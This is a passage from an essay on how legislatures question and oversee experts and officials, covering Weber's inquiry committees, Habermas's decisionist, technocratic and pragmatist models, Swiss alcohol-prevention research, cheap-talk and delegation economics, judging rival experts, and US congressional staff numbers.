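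Weber had designed the right of inquiry for use against heads of departments, who have to return to parliament for their budgets. A retired field marshal needed nothing from the committee, and punishing him would probably have made him more popular. Weber had also treated public interest in committee hearings as a sign of political maturity, but Germans followed this hearing closely and it helped spread a falsehood. The committee then stopped meeting in public. Its members eventually agreed that Germany had handled an important chance of peace without due care, but by then few people were paying attention.

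### What the questioners need

Questioning works best when members know what to ask, understand the answer, can compare it with another expert's and can punish a lie. The war committee knew what to ask because it had documents. The British MPs who questioned Iain Duncan Smith had no reason to ask about a restart of Universal Credit they had not heard of. A motion for a Bundestag inquiry must describe its subject precisely, according to the Bundestag's *Committees of inquiry*, so somebody must already suspect something specific, perhaps because of an audit or a leak.

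Members of parliament need time and help to understand the answers they get, and the help may come from the people under investigation. The war committee relied on four secretaries who had trained as civil servants under the Empire. The secretaries chose the literature and the experts, prepared the examination of witnesses, and could delay the release of files or classify them as secret, so members depended on officials even within their own committee. The volume of material is another obstacle, as with the final report of the party-funding inquiry, which was about 800 pages long.

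The war committee did obtain rival expertise when it commissioned the legal historian Hermann Kantorowicz, who concluded from the files on the outbreak of war that Germany shared responsibility for it. He also found that three quarters of the documents in the defence of its conduct that the government published in 1914 were falsified. The Foreign Office blocked his report, which did not appear until 1967. An independent expert is of little use to parliament if the department he is investigating can block publication of his findings.

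Committees find it hardest to punish a lie. The oath is of little use against a witness like Hindenburg, who mostly gave judgments about blame, because a prosecutor would have to prove that he knowingly misstated a fact. An AI advisor will answer any number of questions, but nobody can prosecute it for a false answer. In Germany, prosecution of a witness is possible but unlikely. Andreas Scheuer, a former transport minister, went on trial in Berlin in September 2026, accused of giving false testimony to a Bundestag inquiry into his failed plan for a car toll. He denies it. The failure cost Germany nearly €250 million, according to ntv's *Scheuer weist Vorwurf der Falschaussage zu Pkw-Maut zurück* (2026).

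Former federal ministers rarely face trial, as ntv's *Ex-Minister Scheuer wegen Vorwurf der Falschaussage vor Gericht* (2026) noted on the opening day. A rare prosecution might still deter others, much as Weber hoped a rare inquiry would, provided ministers think a lie is likely to come out. MOZ's *Pkw-Maut* (2026) reported that the court is due to give its verdict before Christmas, years after Scheuer left office.

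## Three models of how experts and politicians divide decisions

An inquiry can reveal what officials knew, but not which parts of a decision they should have made. Weber thought politicians should choose the ends and experts should find the means. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) called this the decisionist model and compared it with two others in "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", a 1963 essay published in English in 1970. In the technocratic model, technical necessity leaves politicians little to choose. In the pragmatist model, experts, politicians and the public revise ends and means together.

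Suppose a new respiratory disease is spreading and a government has to decide how long to close the schools. Its modellers estimate that eight weeks is the shortest closure that would keep patients from outnumbering hospital beds. The three models differ on what ministers should do with that estimate.

### Politicians choose the ends

Weber wanted the division in order to protect politicians from experts. Edenhofer and Kowarsch explain in *Ausbruch aus dem stahlharten Gehäuse der Hörigkeit* (2015) that he feared experts would present their proposals as the only possible ones, and so make political decisions before parliament could. The division also fits the different kinds of honour he expected of officials and politicians.

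In this model the cabinet sets the goal, for example that no hospital should have to turn a patient away. The modellers work out that this requires an eight-week closure, and the cabinet orders it. All the value judgements are in the goal, and voters who dislike the goal know to blame the cabinet.

Habermas objected to the view of values behind this arrangement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes decisionism as the belief that political values are subjective and beyond the reach of argument, so leaders can only pick between them or add up people's preferences. Under decisionism, voters approve or disapprove every few years, and discussion in between changes nothing. Weber's position was less extreme. He thought a scholar could tell a politician what he would have to sacrifice for an aim and whether it conflicted with his other aims, but not which aim to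 prefer. On his view, a modeller could properly warn the cabinet that closing schools would keep many nurses at home with their children, leaving some hospital beds without staff.

### How much evidence is enough

Experts cannot keep to the facts as neatly as decisionism requires, because they have to decide when the evidence is good enough to call something a fact. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that, since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would require far more evidence to accept that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles was sound. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and applied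 it to science used in policy.

Suppose, for example, that the case for closing schools depends on whether children readily spread the disease, and modellers put the chance of this at 30 per cent. Ministers could err by closing schools needlessly, which does harm *C*, or by wrongly leaving them open, which does harm *O*. Closing is better when the probability that children readily spread the disease is greater than *C* / (*C* + *O*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent and the schools should stay open. If wrongly leaving them open is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent and they should close.

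An adviser who tells the cabinet there is "no good evidence" that children spread the disease has therefore applied a threshold for what counts as good evidence, and that threshold implies a view of how much illness must be prevented to justify the lost lessons.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report the 30 per cent and let someone else weigh the costs. This is good advice for anyone briefing a minister, and it leaves the largest value judgement to the minister. Scientists still make others, because the 30 per cent depends on earlier choices, such as which studies to trust and whether a child who tests positive without symptoms counts as a case. The modellers cannot bring each of these choices to the cabinet, and Douglas concluded that scientists should take responsibility for them. According to Sokolovska,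 Fecher and Wagner (2019), in *Communication on the Science-Policy Interface*, she holds that scientists who give advice must consider what would follow if they were wrong. But she did not think that values could replace evidence. A modeller may ask for stronger proof because an error would be deadly, but may not believe that children are harmless because closing schools would be sad.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch discuss the earthquake that killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. Shortly before it, members of an official risk commission had advised residents to stay calm and remain at home, and some apparently died because they did. A court convicted the experts of communicating the risk badly, not of failing to predict the earthquake. Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that the advice to stay at home rested on a value judgement, since a small chance of a disaster can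 be a reason to take precautions. The case is more complicated than their account suggests, because in 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and upheld only the conviction of Bernardo De Bernardinis, a civil protection official who had reassured the public on television. But he too presented a judgement about acceptable risk as though it followed from the science.

### Experts leave little to choose

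The wish to replace biased politicians with impartial experts is old, and Sokolovska and colleagues connect it with Francis Bacon and Henri de Saint-Simon. Habermas was responding to more recent writers. In 1961 the German sociologist Helmut Schelsky described a "technical state", whose leaders analyse, plan and carry out instead of ruling. Such a state needs no justification except that it works, and politics survives only where its technology is still imperfect. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that once the specialists have finished, usually only one reasonable solution remains, and a politician who chooses another does so at his own risk.

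Ellul deplored rule by experts, and Schenuit (2017), in *Modelle wissenschaftlicher Politikberatung auf dem Prüfstand*, reads Schelsky as pointing out its danger.

In a technocratic government, the modellers would report that hospitals will overflow unless schools close for eight weeks, and ministers would announce the closure. The ministers might say they were "following the science", as many governments did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Nobody in the cabinet would have chosen a goal, because keeping hospitals from overflowing looks like a necessity.

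The value judgements remain, but they are now part of the modellers' calculation. It counts hospital beds, leaves out lost lessons, and treats a shortage of beds as something to avoid whatever the consequences. A modeller may have made both choices simply because figures on beds were easy to get. Kowarsch (2010), in *Struktur- und Rollenmodelle der wissenschaftlichen Politikberatung (wPB)*, observes that even choosing which scenarios to show a politician involves such judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes his broader complaint that elites who turn questions about how to live into technical problems for experts remove the need for the public to discuss them. Everyone wants economic growth or security, for instance, but people can disagree about which kind and who should lose out for it.

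Kowarsch notes that politicians very often ask scientists to report what they want to hear, so that they can blame science for an unpopular decision. They could use an AI advisor that recommended a single date for reopening schools in the same way. A government that says it is following the science may therefore have already made its decision, in which case it is decisionist in practice but presents itself to the public as technocratic.

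A more basic problem with technocracy is that experts disagree. From the late 1960s scientists argued in public about nuclear power, and politicians used research to support positions they already held. Sokolovska and colleagues describe how science lost authority because people came to see that scientists were uncertain, contradicted one another and were not always neutral. If one competent team recommends closing schools for three weeks and another recommends eight, neither figure is a necessity, and somebody has to choose between them.

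More research often settles such a dispute, as a defender of technocracy can answer, but ministers have to tell parents this week whether the schools will open on Monday. And research can settle only disputes about facts. An epidemiologist and an education researcher might accept all of each other's figures and still recommend different closures, because one cares more about infections and the other about children falling behind.

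### Revising ends and means together

The sociologist Peter Weingart, whom Schenuit cites, concluded that the decisionist model lacks rationality and the technocratic model lacks legitimacy. Habermas hoped to get both from continuous discussion, in which neither experts nor politicians give the orders. Experts explain what is possible and what it would require. Politicians and citizens explain what they need, and may change their minds when they learn what that involves. Experts then use those needs to decide what to study next.

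Edenhofer and Kowarsch show why a goal may have to change. Governments agreed to limit global warming to 2 °C, and scientists then looked for ways to meet that target, much as decisionism prescribes. One relatively cheap way was to burn energy crops on a very large scale, which could endanger forests and push up food prices. Anyone who had supported the target to protect nature and the poor then had a reason to reconsider both the target and the crops.

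Habermas drew here on the American philosopher John Dewey. *Jürgen Habermas's Communicative Democracy* (Raška, 2025) places Habermas's theory of democracy between Dewey and an earlier pragmatist, Charles Sanders Peirce. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey compared citizens to people who wear shoes. The wearer knows best that the shoe pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. An expert who never hears from the wearer may mend the wrong part. On this view, the public helps establish facts as well as choose goals.

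The modellers would bring several options for the schools instead of one: closing them for three weeks, closing them for eight, closing them for eight but keeping classrooms open to the children of hospital staff, or keeping schools open and closing restaurants. They would estimate how each option would affect infections, learning and family incomes. Teachers might point out that a third of their pupils have no computer at home, so online lessons would reach fewer children than the modellers had assumed, and the modellers would redo the estimate. Ministers might then drop the goal of keeping a bed free for everyone regardless of the consequences, and decide that schools should be the last thing to close. People would make value judgements openly at every stage, so others could respond. They might still disagree, and a minister would have to sign the order.

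All this takes time. If infections double every five days, 1,000 infected people become about 7,000 during a two-week consultation. Sokolovska and colleagues add that checking research and putting it into plain language can take too long for an urgent decision. A government can partly get round this by immediately closing schools for a fixed two weeks and holding the discussion during the closure. It could also hold the discussion years earlier, when it writes its epidemic plan, but few parents would attend a meeting about a disease that does not exist yet.

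The lack of an interested public is the harder problem. Cook (2001), in *The Talking Cure in Habermas's Republic*, objects that citizens could debate the matters affecting them "freely and at length" only in a much more democratic society than the present one, with media that kept them accurately informed. Habermas partly agreed, and thought Dewey naive for taking a functioning public for granted. The people who join a consultation on schools are likely to have free evenings and strong opinions, and may not include the parents of the children without computers. The discussion can then mislead a minister who relies on it about what the public wants, much as a single expert can mislead her about the facts.

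### A test in the Swiss cantons

Few researchers have checked whether any of these arrangements produces better policy. Sager (2004) tried to do so for the prevention of alcohol abuse in Switzerland, in *Verwaltung, Politik und Wissenschaft in der kantonalen Alkoholprävention*. The country's 26 cantons share the same national setting but have wide freedom in this field and use it very differently. In the summer of 1999, he sent them a 15-page questionnaire. Twenty-one cantons replied, and in most of them the head of the office responsible for prevention answered it.

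Sager divided the technocratic model in two, according to whether administrators or scientists dominate, and scored each canton on the resulting four models. A canton scored high on decisionism, for example, if its government set the direction of policy without consulting the administration, its parliament had decisive influence, and science played no part in politics.

Sager then compared these scores with two outcomes. One was the breadth of the canton's policy, which he calculated from the respondent's ratings of how important each of 17 measures was. He assumed that a wide mix of measures works best against a problem with many causes. The other was whether the respondent agreed that the canton could reach its own goals. The table gives the correlations, which can run from −1 to 1. Sager treated correlations of 0.3 or more, in either direction, as worth noting.

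| Model | Breadth of policy | Reaching its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisionist | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Pragmatist | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Technocratic, led by administrators | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Technocratic, led by scientists | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Cantons where administrators dominated tended to have broader policies, and cantons where either scientists or politicians dominated were more likely to report reaching their goals. The pragmatist model had no notable link with either outcome. Sager concluded that a strong administration working closely with researchers did best overall, though he inferred this from the separate correlations and did not test the combination.

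His interviews suggested that this was because prevention pays off slowly and gives a politician nothing to show before the next election. One interviewee said that a 20-year-old drug addict on the street attracts far more sympathy, and so more public money, than a lonely alcoholic of 50. Cantons with more decisionist arrangements put more weight on help for identifiable people, such as counselling and individual interventions. The decisionist model was also more common where prevention was decentralised, perhaps because politicians find a divided administration easier to control. Sager later argued in an English article, *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (2007), that the models describe ways of governing that actually exist.

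The figures are weak evidence. Only the correlation of 0.39 is statistically significant, and only at the 10 per cent level. Among eight correlations, chance alone would produce about one such result. Sager responded that the 21 cantons that replied are nearly all of the 26, so the weaker correlations at least describe those 21. But he did not control for other differences between them, such as wealth or language, and he acknowledged that he could not check the answers against what the cantons did. Cantons with modest goals can also reach them more easily. Because officials answered the questions, those who felt in charge may have judged their own programmes more kindly.

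Sager's versions of the models also differ from the originals. Weber's politician asks experts how to achieve his goals, whereas Sager's decisionist canton ignores science. Nine of the 21 cantons said that research findings usually play no role for their politicians, and only three reported a quick and intensive exchange between science and politics. A canton counted as pragmatist if its government consulted the administration closely, its parliament intervened only through the budget, and research reached politics after a delay. These criteria leave out the public, whose part in the discussion distinguishes Habermas's third model from the other two.

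## What a non-expert can learn from a biased expert

Under any of Habermas's models, politicians have to listen to experts whose goals may differ from their own. Engineers may want safer bridges than a minister would pay for, and officials may want a larger department. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from such an adviser when she knows the direction of his bias but cannot check what he tells her.

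### Why the engineers cannot give an exact figure

Suppose a minister must decide how much to spend on flood defences. The right amount for her own aims lies somewhere between nothing and £1 billion, and before taking advice she thinks every amount in that range is equally likely. Her engineers know the right amount. But she knows that they worry about floods more than she does and would like her to spend £100 million more than that amount, whatever it is.

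If she took their figure at face value, they would add £100 million to it. Expecting that, she would subtract £100 million, and they would then add £200 million. Each adjustment would prompt another, so she cannot believe any exact figure. Economists call such advice cheap talk, because the adviser can make one statement as easily as another. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the adviser can still convey some information. In equilibrium, when neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

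Here there are two ranges, divided at £300 million. When the engineers report "low", the minister spends £150 million, the middle of the lower range. When they report "high", she spends £650 million. The engineers have no reason to lie. If the right amount is £250 million, they would like £350 million, which is closer to £150 million than to £650 million, so they say "low". If the right amount is £350 million, they would like £450 million, so they say "high". If it is exactly £300 million, they would like £400 million, which is equally far from £150 million and £650 million.

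To find the dividing point, write the amounts as numbers from 0 to 1, the engineers' bias as *b* (here 0.1) and the dividing point as *c*. The minister spends *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". At the dividing point the engineers want *c* + *b*, which must be halfway between those two sums:

*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, so *c* = 1/2 − 2*b* = 0.3

The same condition makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4. Three ranges would therefore have widths of *x*, *x* + 0.4 and *x* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if *x* is zero. So the engineers have only two credible messages.

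Economists usually measure the minister's loss as the square of her error, so large mistakes count for more. Without advice she would spend £500 million, and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With two messages, her expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Her typical error (the square root of the expected loss) falls from about £289 million to about £176 million.

The engineers' bias hurts them too. Their expected loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if they could commit to telling the exact truth. Even two useful messages are not guaranteed. If the minister ignores everything the engineers tell her, they have no reason to make their messages informative, and she is right to ignore uninformative messages.

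### When to let the expert decide

The minister could instead let the engineers set the budget. They would always spend £100 million too much, for a loss of 0.1², or 0.01, which is less than a third of her loss when they only advise. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a decision-maker does better to hand over a decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between her and the expert is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Experts who make the decision themselves have no reason to disguise what they know, so the decision reflects their full knowledge as well as their bias.

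The table shows how this changes as the engineers' bias grows. In the last column, the engineers may spend any amount up to a ceiling that the minister sets at the level best for her.

| Engineers' bias | Credible messages | Loss with advice | Loss if they decide | Loss if they decide under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| £100 million | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
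| £200 million | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| £300 million | none | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| £400 million | none | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Advice becomes worthless once the bias reaches £250 million. A complete handover is still better than deciding alone until *b*² equals 1/12, at a bias of about £289 million. Above that, a minister who can only choose between the two should ignore her engineers and spend £500 million. If she can instead let the engineers decide up to a spending ceiling, the best ceiling is £1 billion minus their bias, so £700 million for engineers who want £300 million too much. This is better than deciding alone until the bias reaches £500 million.

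Deferring to a mildly biased expert can therefore be rational, and a minister who signs whatever her officials propose is not necessarily weak or lazy. But whether she should defer depends on how much she already knows. If she knew that the right amount was between £400 million and £600 million, her loss from deciding alone would be only about 0.003, and she should decide herself even though her engineers are no more biased than before. She also has to know roughly how large their bias is, and they have no more reason to be frank about that than about floods. Her loss does not include whatever voters lose when an unelected official makes the choice.

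Handing over a decision is also difficult because the experts must believe the minister won't overrule them. If the engineers expect her to trim their budget, they will pad it, and she will again have to interpret their messages. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. Experts who fear a veto have reason to propose what she will accept instead of what they think best, so she learns less from their proposal. British ministers have the final say on most matters, and to give it up credibly they need something like the law that put the Bank of England in charge of interest rates.

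Hiring more competent experts does not automatically help either. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes a wide class of circumstances in which an adviser's competence is in tension with the quality of the advice a leader can expect.

### Advisers who want opposite things

A second adviser helps if his bias is opposite to the first's. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan model a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. If both want her to overspend, she learns no more from the pair than from the less biased one alone, but she always gains by hearing both if one wants her to spend too much and the other too little.

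Suppose the finance ministry would like to spend £100 million less than the minister would, and the engineers ask for £500 million. If the finance ministry agrees, the minister can be fairly confident that the figure is not too high, because the finance ministry would have preferred a lower one. If it objects, she learns less, because it would have wanted to cut an honest figure too. Krishna and Morgan found that one round of advice never reveals the whole truth, but that an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can. The princes' councils that Weber described were somewhat like this.

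But both experts in Krishna and Morgan's model know the truth. A finance ministry usually sees only the figures that the engineers send it. If the engineers leave out a survey, the ministry can do little except suspect them. An adviser with opposite interests is therefore a poor substitute for the model's second expert if he has no access to the facts.

### Facts that an expert can hide but not forge

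The minister can learn much more if the engineers must support their request with documents. Suppose a river survey shows the right amount, and the engineers can withhold it but cannot alter it. Engineers whose survey supports £1 billion will show it, so if they show nothing, the minister can infer that the right amount is lower. Engineers whose survey supports £900 million then have a reason to show theirs too, so that she does not assume they need even less. The same reasoning applies to each smaller amount, so engineers whose survey supports any spending will prefer to show it, and the minister can treat a missing survey as a sign that the river needs no work.

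In their 1985 working paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts used this kind of reasoning to question the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. A decision-maker may not need competition if she reasons strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If she doesn't reason strategically or isn't well informed, competition is generally not enough, though it can make up for her ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

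Weber's dilettante is badly placed to use an expert's silence as evidence. If engineers don't mention a survey, she can't conclude anything from the omission unless she knows the survey exists. She must also be able to tell whether they are hiding a survey or never carried one out. A right to see files deals with both problems, which is a good reason to value it above a right to ask questions. It is less useful for service knowledge that nobody has written down.

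### Complaints from the people affected

Politicians can also leave some oversight to people outside government. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise agencies. In "police patrols", Congress itself examines a sample of the agencies' work for problems. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups procedures for complaining and waits for them to do so. Fire alarms suit a non-expert well, because a farmer can report a flooded field without any training in hydrology.

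In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (1994), the political scientist Kathleen Bawn summarizes the argument that Congress may control agencies even when it seems to make little effort to watch them, because the prospect of complaints deters officials. But the people who complain have something at stake, so their reports are not necessarily credible.

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) addresses a related dispute. Some scholars assumed that officials would systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegation would amount to abdication. Others assumed that legislators' oversight was enough to prevent this. In another article that year, which Bawn reviewed, Lupia and McCubbins gave three reasons why Congress might believe an outside report. The source may have to give something up to make it, the source may face a penalty for lying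 (such as a damaged reputation), or Congress may know that the source shares its goals.

Bawn thought their main example misplaced the interest groups. It put the groups' aims between those of Congress and the agency, whereas the groups in regulatory disputes are usually the winners and losers, and their aims are more extreme than either's. Congress also tends to know what they want. On clean air, for instance, it is more certain what the Sierra Club, an environmental group, or the National Coal Association wants than what current policy achieves. That brings Congress close to Krishna and Morgan's favourable case, with two advisers of known and opposite leanings. But one side may be much less organised than the other. A coal company already employs people who can work out the effects of a new rule, while families living near a power station would have to pay someone to do it.

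Fire alarms reveal bad results much better than bad estimates, because people can complain only about what they notice. People who live behind a flood wall that is too low may not find out until water comes over it, and prospective Universal Credit claimants had no way of knowing in 2012 that its software was insecure.

The theory is also hard to test, for the same reason as Weber's "rod of chastisement". According to a Cato Institute case study of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces competition and consumer law, outsiders will see little of congressional control if it works well. Hearings and investigations are a "club behind the door", and the more effective the club is, the less often Congress needs to use it.

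### Officials who want a bigger budget

Sobel and Crawford take the expert's bias as given. The American economist William Niskanen offered an explanation for it in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that officials want as large a budget as possible, because salary, reputation and power tend to rise with it. A government bureau is often the only supplier of its service. It also knows what the service costs, while the legislature that pays for it does not, and it can judge fairly well how much the legislature values the work. It can therefore offer a whole programme at one price, which the legislature can only accept or reject.

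Suppose a legislature values the first kilometre of flood wall at £10 million, and each further kilometre at £100,000 less than the one before. Each kilometre costs £6 million to build. The legislature should stop at 40 kilometres, where another kilometre is worth only what it costs. Those 40 kilometres would cost £240 million and be worth about £320 million. Niskanen's bureau offers 80 kilometres for £480 million, or nothing. The legislature has no reason to refuse, since 80 kilometres are worth about £480 million to it, but it loses the whole £80 million gain because the second 40 kilometres cost more than they are worth.

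The bureau's power in this example depends on the legislature's passivity. Gary Miller and Terry Moe showed in 1983 that the result changes if the legislature conceals how much it values the work and makes the bureau state its price for different amounts. Bendor and Moe (1985) objected more broadly that formal models had left out the three-way relationship between bureaus, politicians and interest groups, even though scholars of bureaucracy agreed that it mattered. Niskanen's calculation does not include, for example, complaints from people paying for unnecessary walls.

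Much of the evidence also goes against Niskanen. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that US federal employees' salaries had little to do with how fast their agencies grew, which removes one of the main reasons for wanting growth. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials gain almost nothing from money that passes straight through to benefit claimants or contractors, and would rather work in a small, prestigious office close to ministers. That fits Britain's decision from 1988 to move much routine work out of its central departments into separate agencies. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found that the Federal Trade Commission's choice of cases varied with the political views of the senators who oversaw it, which would not be expected of an uncontrolled bureau. Niskanen later revised his assumption that officials seek the largest total budget. He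 concluded that they seek the largest surplus over the minimum cost of their work, which they can spend as they like.

Officials may be biased, but a minister cannot assume that they always lean towards spending more. The damaging error on Universal Credit was an impossibly early deadline, which a minister on guard only against padded budgets would not have caught.

### Choosing between two experts

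A minister often does not know how her advisers lean, or whether they know the truth. When two of them disagree, she faces Goldman's question of whether someone who remains a novice can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence, which are not equally useful to her: the experts' arguments, agreement from others, credentials, interests and track record.

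A non-expert can seldom judge experts' arguments directly, because she cannot tell whether the technical premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves the main ones unanswered. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence that the first has greater expertise, but it can easily mislead her, since a well-coached witness can also answer quickly and smoothly. Credentials show that established members of a field were satisfied with someone's training. They are less useful when the whole field is mistaken, because the people who award them share the mistake.

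Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to study their more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that their money distorted the results, but it gives a novice a reason to look for a study with a different sponsor. She will find it much harder to spot a bias that everyone in a field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding.

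A non-expert can count the experts on each side of a disagreement, but how strong that evidence is depends on how they reached their opinions. Suppose the minister thinks a flood wall is equally likely to hold or fail, and an engineer judges such walls correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether they are sound or not. If he tells her it will hold, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, because he is four times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false (0.8/0.2). She should now be 80 per cent confident. If a second, equally accurate engineer inspects the wall independently and agrees, the odds rise by another factor of four, to 16:1, or about 94 per cent. If he only repeats what the first engineer told him, he would agree whether or not the wall was sound, so she should stay at 80 per cent.

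A second expert's agreement can add nothing even if he is not a slavish follower of the first. Goldman shows that this is true even of someone who agrees with the first expert only 40 per cent of the time, if he is equally likely to agree whether the first is right or wrong. The minister needs a second expert who would sometimes catch the first one's mistakes, but he need not be completely independent. If the second engineer reads the first one's calculations and agrees 95 per cent of the time when they are right but 60 per cent when they are wrong, his agreement raises her confidence to about 86 per cent. For the same reason, she gains less from agreement among several AI models if they tend to make the same errors.

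The philosopher David Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can be informative in at least one way. If several competent engineers have each looked into a colleague's past work and decided to defer to him, the minister should count their deference as evidence that he is competent. But the minister should still treat the wall as having been inspected once, because none of them has inspected it.

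Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such answers right must know something others don't, especially when there were so many possible answers that a lucky guess was unlikely. A novice who has identified a few experts this way can also give some credit to the people those experts train or recommend.

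The method works best for forecasts whose outcomes soon become public, such as next week's river level. A wall meant to withstand a once-in-a-century flood may not be tested during the engineer's career. The minister can compare engineers' cost and time forecasts for earlier walls with the actual figures, but if the department holds the old forecasts, she depends on it to show them to her.

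## Legislative staff and the balance with the executive

A legislature can protect itself against biased advisers by employing its own. The US Congress barely did so before 1946. It usually borrowed experts from the departments it was supposed to check, and only two of its committees had expert staff who stayed for long, according to *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2015). Borrowed experts might be honest, but they had little reason to embarrass the departments they would return to.

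Legislative capacity means the staff, money, time and experience that a legislature can put into understanding and making policy. Weber's right of inquiry would give members access to files, but they would still need the time or staff to read them. Kosar (2020) told a House committee that party polarisation and leaders' priorities also affect what a legislature produces, and that the Senate had recently spent much of its floor time on nominations. The number of new laws is therefore a poor measure of capacity.

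### How researchers measure capacity

Most researchers measure a legislature's resources by how many people work for it, what they earn, how long they stay and how many days a year it meets. They often count committee staff separately because they tend to specialise in one subject, while a member's personal staff also answer letters and deal with the press. Tenure matters because someone who has followed a department for ten years remembers its earlier promises.

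The best-known measure of professionalism in American state legislatures is an index by the political scientist Peverill Squire. It compares each legislature with Congress on members' pay, staff per member and days in session, then averages the three ratios. A state that paid its legislators 30 per cent of a congressional salary, had 15 per cent as many staff per member and met for 60 per cent as many days would score (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.60)/3, or 0.35. *A Squire Index Update* (Squire, 2023) lists California, Pennsylvania, New York, Massachusetts and Michigan as the most professional legislatures in 2021. New Hampshire, which last changed its legislators' pay in 1889, was among the five least professional.

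The index changes slowly, so it is better for comparing states than for following one state over time. Because it measures states against Congress, a state's score can also rise when Congress stagnates. Members of Congress, for example, have had no pay rise since 2009. The index also leaves out legislators' experience, so California and Michigan both score near the top even though they limit how long anyone may serve.

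### Fewer committee staff, more staff for leaders

Neither chamber of Congress publishes an authoritative count of its staff, so researchers at the Congressional Research Service counted the names in congressional telephone directories. The table combines House figures from *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) with Senate figures from *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023).

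| Staff | 1977 | 1995 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,891 | 1,258 | 1,170 |
| Senate committees | 1,084 | 915 | 1,194 |
| House members' own offices | 6,556 | 6,502 | 6,680 |
| House leadership offices | 62 | 125 | 188 |
| Senate leadership offices | 44 | 157 | 191 |

House committees lost 35 per cent of their staff between 1994 and 1995, when a new Republican majority carried out a campaign promise to cut committee staff by a third. Staff numbers recovered on Senate committees but never on House committees, so the decline in specialist staff is mainly a House problem.

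The agencies that support Congress shrank as well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive, had more than 5,000 employees around 1980 and 2,989 in 2015. The Congressional Research Service fell from 729 staff in 2004 to 609 in 2015, according to Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017). Congress also closed its technology office in 1995. GAO's budget request for fiscal 2027 would fund the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, 10.2 per cent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. The Congressional Budget Office had 274 staff in March 2026 and expected to shrink to about 268, although Swagel asked Congress to fund 285.

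### What the remaining staff do

Legislative staff can do less policy work even when their number stays the same. In *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices*, Crosson, Furnas and colleagues (2021) used 236,000 quarterly payroll records from 1,090 House members' offices, covering the Congresses elected from 1992 to 2012. They found that members had moved resources from legislative work to representational work, such as helping constituents.

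Crosson and colleagues found the same decline in both parties, which is evidence against the explanation that Republicans who disliked government had deliberately weakened Congress. The decline happened within the offices of members who stayed, sped up when newcomers replaced departing members, and continued when the majority changed hands. Members have less use for policy experts when their leaders write the important bills, and Crosson and colleagues concluded that members were responding to leaders' growing hold over legislation and to close competition for control of the House.

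Furnas and LaPira, in *Congressional Brain Drain*, report that the share of House members' staff who work in Washington fell from more than 70 per cent in the 1970s to 50 per cent in recent years. Petersen's directories suggest a smaller fall, from 64 per cent in 1977 to 49 per cent in 2004, and a partial recovery to 56 per cent in 2023. District staff can also help with oversight. Someone whose benefit payment has not arrived will probably call the local office, which is how many of McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarms" reach Congress.

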